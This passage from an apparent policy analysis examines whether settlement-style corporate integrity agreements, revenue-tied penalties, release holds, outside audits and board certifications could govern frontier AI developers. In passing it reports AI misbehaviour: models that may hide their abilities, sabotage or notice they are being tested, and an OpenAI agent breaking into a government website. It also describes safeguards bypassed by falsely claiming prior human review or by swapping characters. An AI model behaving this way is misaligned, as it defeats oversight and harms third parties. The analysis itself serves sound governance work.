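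The Trump administration already has some of this leverage informally. In June it restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI. In early August it reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers without publishing it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer that needs the government's goodwill to release a model has a strong reason to accept duties. But OIG publishes its agreements and its criteria for exclusion, whereas the administration blocks releases on "unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). Outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping commitments that have not been published.

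The European Union has a more formal power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission can open talks with the provider of a general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk", the law's term for the most severe, large-scale dangers. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

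This route comes closest to a CIA aimed at severe AI risks, because a public authority closes a case in return for future duties and nobody has to prove fraud. The Commission does not appear to have used it yet. Its experience in competition law suggests that it should insist on an outside reviewer. In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, and the Commission relied on the company to report on its own compliance. Microsoft then left the choice out of an update for more than a year. By the time the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013, millions of people had gone without the choice.

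### Should states regulate by settlement?

Critics of regulation by settlement first object that it comes too late. The attorneys general began investigating social media companies in 2021, so a child who was 12 then was about 17 when the Meta judgment took effect. The Grok suits came faster, but still about 11 months after the image tools reached all users. Such delays would be much more serious if a model could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 reduces the problem because it lets a state act on a broken promise before anyone gets hurt. But an investigation and negotiation could still take longer than the model remains in use.

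A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Teenagers who reach their two-hour limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, saying the protections "will only be truly effective" if its peers join in. Similarly, an AI developer under an agreement could spend months on outside tests while a rival released a similar model without them.

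The third complaint is that the states and Meta negotiated in private for two years, whereas a legislature holds hearings and votes on a public text. The judge approved the agreement on the day they filed it, so outsiders had almost no chance to object. The states also had billions of dollars at stake, which may have tempted some of them to accept weaker terms for more money.

Defenders of settlements can reply that states can reach them under existing laws. In September 2026, Congress was still circulating draft bills, while attorneys general had a binding judgment against Meta and were preparing cases against AI companies. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the Meta settlement that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Negotiated terms can also be more detailed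 than a statute, because technical experts from both sides can write them for a specific product.

The other reply is that companies copy terms they have not signed. Health care lawyers read each new CIA closely for signs of what OIG will expect next, and OIG reuses terms it likes. The Meta settlement goes further. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Meta owes roughly 30% of the total only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. This gives the states an incentive of about $5 billion to pursue Meta's rivals, though the rivals have little reason to agree. Neither company responded when Fortune asked for comment.

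Other AI developers are also likely to copy some terms of the agreement and not others. A rival can easily adopt a written policy or a time limit, but it has less reason to invite in an auditor who reports to six attorneys general. Other companies may therefore leave out the terms that make a CIA more than a set of promises. States could deal with this by negotiating with several developers together, as they might if they found similar problems in separate investigations.

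No published proposal appears to apply corporate integrity agreements to frontier AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) comes closest. It proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from tort lawsuits by people injured when customers misuse their models.

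Ball's bargain resembles a CIA because the company accepts outside scrutiny in exchange for relief from a legal threat. It avoids two of the objections to settlements because it would start before any harm occurred and any developer could join. But the developers most likely to volunteer are those that expect to pass certification, whereas OIG offers CIAs to companies it has reason to distrust. The protection from lawsuits would also deprive injured people of a remedy, and a lax certifier could grant it to a developer that had not earned it.

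## What could take the place of exclusion for an AI developer

Exclusion frightens drug companies for three reasons. A single office, OIG, can impose it. OIG does not have to win a trial first, though some companies can get an administrative hearing beforehand. Federal health programs also pay for so many drugs that few large manufacturers could do without that revenue. Several sanctions on AI developers meet the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because governments buy so little from AI developers.

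### What governments buy

Medicare and Medicaid cover roughly 40% of US retail prescription drug spending, according to the government's national health accounts, which include the states' share of Medicaid. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

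Anthropic had expected more than half a billion dollars in recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, according to court filings summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and Fortune put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. Half a billion dollars is about 1.5% of that nine-month total.

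The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from government is harder to establish, but the company is not relying on agencies for money. In September 2026, it offered federal, state, local and tribal governments half-price usage and free licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*.

The table compares exclusion with the sanctions that could replace it.

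| Sanction | Who decides | Trial needed first? | Revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from health programs | OIG | No | Federal programs' share of a company's drug sales, often large |
| Debarment from federal contracts | An official at any agency | No | Under 1% at Anthropic |
| Export restriction on a model | Commerce Department | No | Up to everything the model earns |
| EU fine | European Commission | No | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
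| Withdrawal from the EU market | European Commission | No | Everything the model earns in the EU |
| Penalty under SB 53 | A court, if California's attorney general sues | Yes, unless the company settles | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Loss of a license to release models | A regulator that Congress would have to create or empower | Depends on the statute | Everything the model earns |
| Contempt of court | The judge who entered the consent judgment | No new trial, but a hearing | No fixed limit |

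### Debarment and administrative agreements

Any federal agency can suspend or debar a contractor, and its decision generally binds the whole executive branch. A suspension takes effect at once, while the agency investigates. A debarment usually lasts up to three years, and the company gets notice and a chance to respond. Agencies can let existing contracts continue, so the company may lose only part of its federal business.

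Instead of excluding a company, the official in charge can accept an administrative agreement. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP signed a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and corporate governance, with yearly reports from an independent auditor approved by the agency. BP signed days before a federal auction of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which it could not have entered while suspended. Much of the agency's leverage probably came from the leases, which BP could get only from the federal government. Suspension would probably give an agency less leverage over an AI developer, which could still sell to other customers.

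Debarment could do more damage if it scared off other customers. The best evidence comes from March 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which works much like a debarment from defense work. According to The Standard, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble. Anthropic's finance chief warned that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026.

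Anthropic gave these figures while trying to persuade a court that it was suffering irreparable harm. It may well have lost billions in sales, as it says, but it still earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. A sanction that leaves a company growing this fast is not comparable to exclusion.

### Europe, the states and the courts

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Taking all of a developer's models off the EU market for a year would cost it more revenue than the maximum fine if the EU accounted for more than 3% of its sales.

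The law bases the 3% on revenue from the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would be fined a smaller share of its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so a fine based on 2025 revenue would be much less than 3% of what it earns now.

State penalties are weaker still. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at about $185 million a day. At that rate, California's SB 53 maximum of $1 million per violation equals less than eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes. California's attorney general could allege several violations at once, but it would take about 185 maximum penalties to equal one day's revenue.

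Contempt of court is the strongest sanction available to the states once they have obtained a consent judgment. A judge can fine a company that disobeys the judgment and keep adding to the fine until the company complies. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the defendant's financial resources when setting such fines, so the amount can rise with the company's size.

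The states would not have to prove their original case again, but they would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had broken a clear order. The judgment should therefore name specific tests instead of requiring "adequate testing".

A contempt ruling can also cut off revenue directly. In April 2025 a federal judge in California held Apple in contempt for evading an order about App Store payments, and barred it from taking any commission on purchases made through outside links. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but not the complete ban on commissions. The judge ruled about 15 months after the original order took effect, whereas OIG can send a demand letter within weeks of a missed deadline.

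### Fixed penalties and penalties tied to revenue

A CIA's fixed penalties would mean almost nothing to a frontier developer. At $2,500 a day, a developer that filed its annual report 90 days late would owe $225,000, an amount Anthropic earned every 105 seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

One alternative is to charge 1% of the company's average daily revenue for each day of delay. The table applies both methods to a report that is 90 days late. The first two companies are invented, and Anthropic's annual revenue figure is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

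| Company | Annual revenue | Fixed penalty | Fixed penalty as a share of annual revenue | Penalty at 1% of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clinic | $5 million | $225,000 | 4.5% | About $12,000 |
| Mid-sized provider | $91 million | $225,000 | 0.25% | About $225,000 |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $225,000 | 0.0003% | About $166 million |

Under the percentage method, every company pays 0.25% of a year's revenue. A mid-sized provider would pay about what it does now, so the method is less radical than the figure for Anthropic makes it look.

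The agreement should set the penalty as a percentage of revenue from the most recent quarter, not as a dollar amount fixed at signing. If Anthropic had signed a five-year agreement in mid-2025, a daily penalty fixed at 1% of its daily revenue would have been about $64,000. By the third quarter of 2026, 1% of daily revenue was $1.85 million, or 29 times as much. Profit would be a poor basis for the penalty, since Franzen also reports a loss of $80.7 billion in Anthropic's filing.

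A developer could reasonably object that $166 million is too much for late paperwork. The parties could agree on a lower rate for a late report and a higher one for skipping a safety test or certifying something false. OIG already charges far more for a false certification than for a day's delay.

### Licenses and holds on one model

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission before releasing a model, and the regulator could withdraw that permission. This could meet all three conditions, but Congress would have to pass a law, and the leading developers disagree about how far it should go. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. OpenAI's would require a federal evaluation before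 release, but the evaluators could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

The federal government has already stopped two models without a license system. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Export control is the closest power the US government now has to exclusion, because one department acted without a trial and made a company's newest products unavailable to all their users. But the restrictions did not depend on whether Anthropic had kept its safety commitments.

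A settlement could include a much narrower version of exclusion. If a developer failed to deliver a safety report or to let a reviewer see a required test, it could not release its next model until it had done so. Its existing models would stay available, so customers would not lose anything they already used.

A hold needs no revenue formula because its cost rises with the sales the company misses. If a new model would bring in a quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $46 million a day, a 30-day hold would put nearly $1.4 billion at risk. The true loss would be smaller, since many customers would keep paying for the older model. With that much revenue at stake, a developer might skip a month of testing if it risked only a $1 million penalty.

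Holds have two weaknesses. A developer could keep using the model internally, for example to speed up its own research, unless the agreement also covered internal use. The developer would also press its reviewer hard to finish, because a billion dollars could depend on the reviewer's signature. The hold should therefore end once the developer has done something specific, such as running a test and handing over the results, whether or not the reviewer likes the results. A separate term of the agreement could deal with bad results.

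### Whether customers could do without a developer

OIG has trouble threatening the maker of a unique drug with exclusion because patients would suffer. Critics could make the same argument about a developer whose models run inside government agencies, banks and hospitals.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that AI models are easier to replace. In March 2026, it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers by mid-June. The Pentagon supplied that figure during a public quarrel, and the remaining workflows may have been the hardest to move. Still, several companies sell models that can do similar work.

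The comparison with drugs is more worrying when every customer has to switch at once, because rivals might not have enough computing power to take them all and some customers would lose tools they use for defense. When Anthropic's two models went offline, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that companies had been using them to find flaws in their own code. Government buyers can reduce this problem by using more than one supplier, as the Pentagon now says it will. A ban on new contracts or a hold on one release would avoid most of the problem.

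Another way to spare customers is to punish executives, as OIG did when it excluded three managers of Purdue Frederick. Federal agencies can debar individuals who took part in a contractor's misconduct or had reason to know of it, but that would do little to deter an AI executive because so few of the developer's sales are to the government. Securities law may be more effective, because a court can bar a person who commits securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Once a developer is publicly traded, a chief executive who lied to investors about safety tests could lose the job. But a bar requires proof of fraud in court, and the person could stay on as a researcher or adviser with much the same influence.

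### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A sanction that the government can impose without a trial is also open to political abuse. The Pentagon dispute is a test case because the government punished a developer for keeping restrictions on how its models could be used.

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused. He made the formal supply-chain determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. President Trump had also ordered all federal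 agencies to stop using the company's models.

Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts disagreed about the result. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), she found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She also blocked Trump's ban and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company.

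In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during a military operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since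 2018.

The Pentagon, like any buyer, could have refused terms that didn't suit it and used another supplier. The order to contractors went much further, since it would have cut Anthropic off from companies' ordinary civilian work. Anthropic argued that the law did not allow this and required the Pentagon to protect its supply chain by the least restrictive means. Whichever court is right, officials used a procurement power to try to make a developer give up limits it had set on its own technology. An agency with a power like OIG's over AI developers could also try to make them give up promises in their safety frameworks.

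OIG's procedures offer some protection against this. It is not negotiating to buy the company's product on better terms, and when it excludes a company for breach, it must cite a duty in a published agreement. An AI agency should have the same limits. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes another limit for emergencies. An order to halt or recall a model would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June order within days, when Anthropic was calling the flaw that prompted it minor and saying that rival models had it too.

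States could get some of the force of exclusion without creating such an agency by writing revenue-based penalties and a hold on the next release into a consent judgment. The parties would agree on the triggers in advance, and a judge would decide whether one had occurred, so an attorney general with a political grudge would have to prove a breach. But a 15-month contempt case like Apple's would be far too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months. The judgment should therefore make the hold automatic when a report is missing and leave the developer to ask the judge to lift it.

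## Outside review of an AI developer's safety work

A penalty or a hold on a developer's next model works only if someone can find out whether the developer broke its agreement. An outside reviewer could check whether the developer followed its safety framework, much as a drug company's reviewer checks payments against written rules. Judging whether the developer's models are safe is a separate and much harder task.

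### What a reviewer could test

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. A reviewer could check compliance much as a claims reviewer checks a bill, by counting the days between consecutive rounds of tests. Two competent reviewers would almost always get the same answer, and neither would need to know much about AI.

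Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that developers whose AI systems could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage make "a strong argument" that the systems will not do so. To assess that argument, a reviewer would have to decide whether the company's tests could have caught a model that was hiding its abilities, and whether its monitoring would detect sabotage in time. Two experts could read the same evidence and disagree. Failing to meet the standard would not clearly be a breach, since Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will.

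Anthropic promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. A reviewer could test this by running the same attacks against the old and new filters and comparing how many got through. The test takes technical skill, but it gives a definite answer for those attacks. It would not show how the filters handle an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

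Checking compliance is worthwhile because a developer that skips its own tests is less likely to notice a danger. But a developer could follow every rule in a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, or break a rule by running a test a few days late without making anyone less safe.

### Reviews of developers so far

Anthropic did miss the three-month deadline. In October 2024, after a year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) published the results of a review of its own compliance, which found four shortfalls:

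- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced its tests of how well models work autonomously without first updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts.
- Its tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

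An outsider could have found the first two by reading documents. The third is more serious because a test that doesn't elicit a model's best performance could miss a dangerous ability. It also takes an expert to spot this weakness. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk.

The review is evidence that a developer can check its own compliance and publish unflattering results. But Anthropic chose what to look for and how to describe it. It also responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It may have had good reasons, since it said the extra time improved the tests, but a drug company under a CIA cannot extend its own deadline after missing it.

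Outsiders have mostly worked on the harder question of what the models can do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations in which the research group METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and the company Irregular for hacking ability. Developers also obtain standard security certifications. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any of this outside work covered compliance with safety frameworks.

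### Proposals for auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for outside audits. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. An audit would cover misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it.

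Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
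| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, auditors would need access to the inner workings of models, records of training and computing use, board papers and staff. Developers have good reasons to protect some of this material, since a leak could help a rival or a hostile government. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize or analyze material that auditors may not see, but they would then have to trust that system.

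Like a CIA's reviewer, an AI auditor working at AAL-1 could miss a lie supported by thorough documentation. An agreement with a developer that has already misled the public should therefore aim for at least AAL-2, though its drafters should not expect the auditor to uncover a determined deception.

Many contributors to the proposal work for organizations that already test models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions. They have an interest in more auditing, but they also know firsthand how much developers let outsiders see. The proposal acknowledges how much is missing.

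Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit department that would report directly to the board. It could audit models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or governance (such as who can approve a release). Model audits give the most direct information about danger. They also cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer, but a company with an excellent release committee could still misjudge a model.

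The company could staff the department itself, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal audit chief with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favor the combination because the company can then give different people different levels of access. An internal department cannot replace an outside reviewer, since its staff depend on the company for their jobs. But it could do the frequent checks, and an outside reviewer could repeat a sample of them, much as OIG sometimes allows at drug companies.

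*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examines how to make such checks effective. It covers seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a system needs a capable institution to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. When one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. The table gives the study's ratings of four options for AI.

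| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards enforced by a new federal institute | High | High | High |
| Security approval for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

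These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews. They concern protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering, not whether the models behave safely. The rating for federal approval may be too favorable for the largest developers. Mitch and colleagues expect federal business to be the main incentive, but Anthropic, for one, earns very little from it.

A CIA has all four elements: requirements, verification, enforcement and an institution. OIG is the institution, and exclusion is the ultimate means of enforcement. A court-approved settlement with an AI developer could supply the first three without a new statute. It would still need an institution with enough expertise to understand the reviewer's findings, and it would cover only the developer that signed it.

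### Government testing agreements

The federal government already tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had already renegotiated theirs, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

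The agreements let the center test models before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

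These tests can expose flaws. In earlier work with Anthropic, the center found that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both problems. But the center tested only the model and did not check whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

Developers take part voluntarily, and NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". NIST's announcement includes no penalty for withholding a model and no duty to fix what a test finds. President Trump's executive order of June 2 added a voluntary review period before release, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government can still pressure developers by other means, as it did in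 June when it restricted exports of two Anthropic models.

The US center for AI safety would need to be much stronger to supervise something like a corporate integrity agreement. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money and attention.

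### The auditors due by the end of 2026

A separate White House agreement comes closer to a compliance review. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. This closely resembles the structure of a CIA, with the large exception that the accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no regulatory requirements.

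In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. If the auditor helped the company write them, it would later be checking its own work, which OIG's independence rules for reviewers are meant to prevent.

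The companies have no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A state attorney general could still build on the accord. If a company already had an auditor, a settlement could require the company to send the auditor's reports to the state and to pay a penalty if it obstructed the work. That would probably be easier to negotiate than a new system of review.

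### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer draws 100 release decisions at random from a developer's records and finds that all of them followed the rules. The developer may still have broken its rules in other decisions. If a fraction p of all decisions broke the rules, the chance of drawing 100 that followed them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the developer broke the rules in no more than about 3% of decisions.

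A developer makes too few major releases for this kind of sampling. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between them at roughly 110 days, or about 17 releases over a five-year agreement, so a reviewer should examine every one. Sampling is more useful for frequent decisions, such as minor updates, staff access to unreleased models, or exemptions from safety filters for trusted customers. If a developer granted 2,000 exemptions in a year, a sample of 100 with no violations would suggest that no more than about 60 of the 2,000 broke the rules, which may be good enough for a routine duty.

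A lower limit takes a much larger sample. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the reviewer would need a sample of about 3,000 decisions with no failures. The sample must also come from a complete list of decisions. If managers approve some exemptions by phone and never record them, the reviewer cannot include them in the sample.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions provides very little information about rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe, a random sample of 100 would miss every such decision 99% of the time. Even if the sample included one, the reviewer might pass it, because the developer could have followed all its rules and still misjudged the model.

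Tests of the models have the same limit. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a random sample, it might still comply with up to 3% of such requests, or 30,000 out of a million. That estimate assumes the model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that one model often considered the possibility that it was being tested.

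### Pass marks, reviewers and release schedules

Skeptics can object that nobody agrees on how safe a model has to be, so a reviewer who certified one as safe would be presenting a personal opinion as an official finding. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

This is a good reason not to ask for such a certificate, but a compliance review doesn't need one. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the framework. On the harder question, the reviewer could write an opinion that sets out the evidence and the reviewer's confidence, without declaring that the model has passed. Anthropic already aims to have outsiders review its published risk reports in roughly this way.

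One problem with relying on the company's framework is that the company can change it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The original version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic turned its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead.

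A reviewer would have to test each decision against the version of the rules in force when it was made, and even a perfect score would not show whether the rules had become weaker. An agreement could fix the most important duties for its full term, but fixed tests go out of date, so it would be better to let the developer replace a test if the reviewer confirms that the new one is at least as demanding and the government does not object.

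Finding reviewers may be harder than writing the rules, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to have worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to become director of CAISI in 2026. He lost the job four days later, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, and his removal may reflect that dispute more than any lack of independence on his part. But any government or audit firm that hires such experts will face similar questions about their independence.

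Auditors are also scarce. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that AVERI, the research institute he runs, plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a large auditor. Six companies are now supposed to hire auditors within the same few weeks, and some may have to settle for a firm with little experience of AI.

The shortage of experts matters less for compliance work. According to Gomez and colleagues, ordinary information technology and security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring, and established methods exist for auditing governance. The scarce experts could then concentrate on the models. This would not make reviewers independent, however, and the factory audits in Gujarat show the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit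 firms, and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. That gives some protection against managers choosing sympathetic reviewers, but the trust is still part of the company's governance.

Annual reviews would also lag behind releases. A developer releasing a major model every 110 days would put out three or four between reviews, and customers might have stopped using the first before the reviewer reported on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically withdraw it when those conditions change.

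A developer and a state could agree to have different duties reviewed on different timetables. The reviewer could examine governance once a year and confirm before each major release that the developer had run the required tests and handed over the results. A serious incident could trigger an extra review, and software could monitor for changes between reviews. More frequent checks would take more of the safety staff's time, so it would make sense to reserve them for the most important duties.

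A review can be useful even after a model's release, because a company that skipped a test for one release will probably skip it for the next unless someone finds out why. But the review cannot undo the first release. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, people can keep using the model whatever the reviewer finds.

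## Board certification, incident reports and staff disclosures at an AI developer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took weeks to notice. An annual review would have been too slow to help. Under a corporate integrity agreement, the Office of Inspector General also relies on signed statements, prompt incident reports and protected channels for staff disclosures. All three could work at an AI developer, but the wording used for drug companies would need changes.

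### Who approves a release now

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a deputy, who decides. Under the April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information about these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

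Anthropic's October 2024 policy let the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead. Before doing so, they had to share their decision, the evidence and any internal criticism with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils approve the company's response to a dangerous capability.

Managers therefore make the decision at all three companies, and directors mostly watch. None appears to publish a yearly statement, signed by every director, that the company followed its safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to this. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. ARI would also have each developer name an officer responsible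 for its framework.

### What a director could honestly certify

No director could honestly certify that a frontier model will behave. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed", according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. But directors can find out whether the company ran its tests and what its own experts thought of them. A resolution could read:

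> The board has made a reasonable inquiry into the company's compliance with its safety framework this year, including a meeting with the head of safety at which no other manager was present. To the best of the board's knowledge, the company completed every required test before each release, apart from the exceptions listed in the attachment, which also includes every written objection from safety staff and management's reply.

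Suppose the framework requires a test of hacking ability. The model scores below the danger threshold, but the safety team thinks the test missed much of what the model can do and asks for two more weeks. The chief executive releases the model on schedule.

The directors could sign truthfully without vouching that the chief executive was right, because the company ran the test and the attachment would include the team's objection. The state would learn of a dispute that might otherwise stay inside the company, and it could ask the outside reviewer to look at the test. Some readers would still find this kind of certification too weak.

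The case is harder if the team says the test was too poor to count as the required test. The directors may not be able to settle that, so they should list it as a disputed exception. They will be more willing to do so if the agreement sets no penalty for an honest exception and a heavy one for a false certification.

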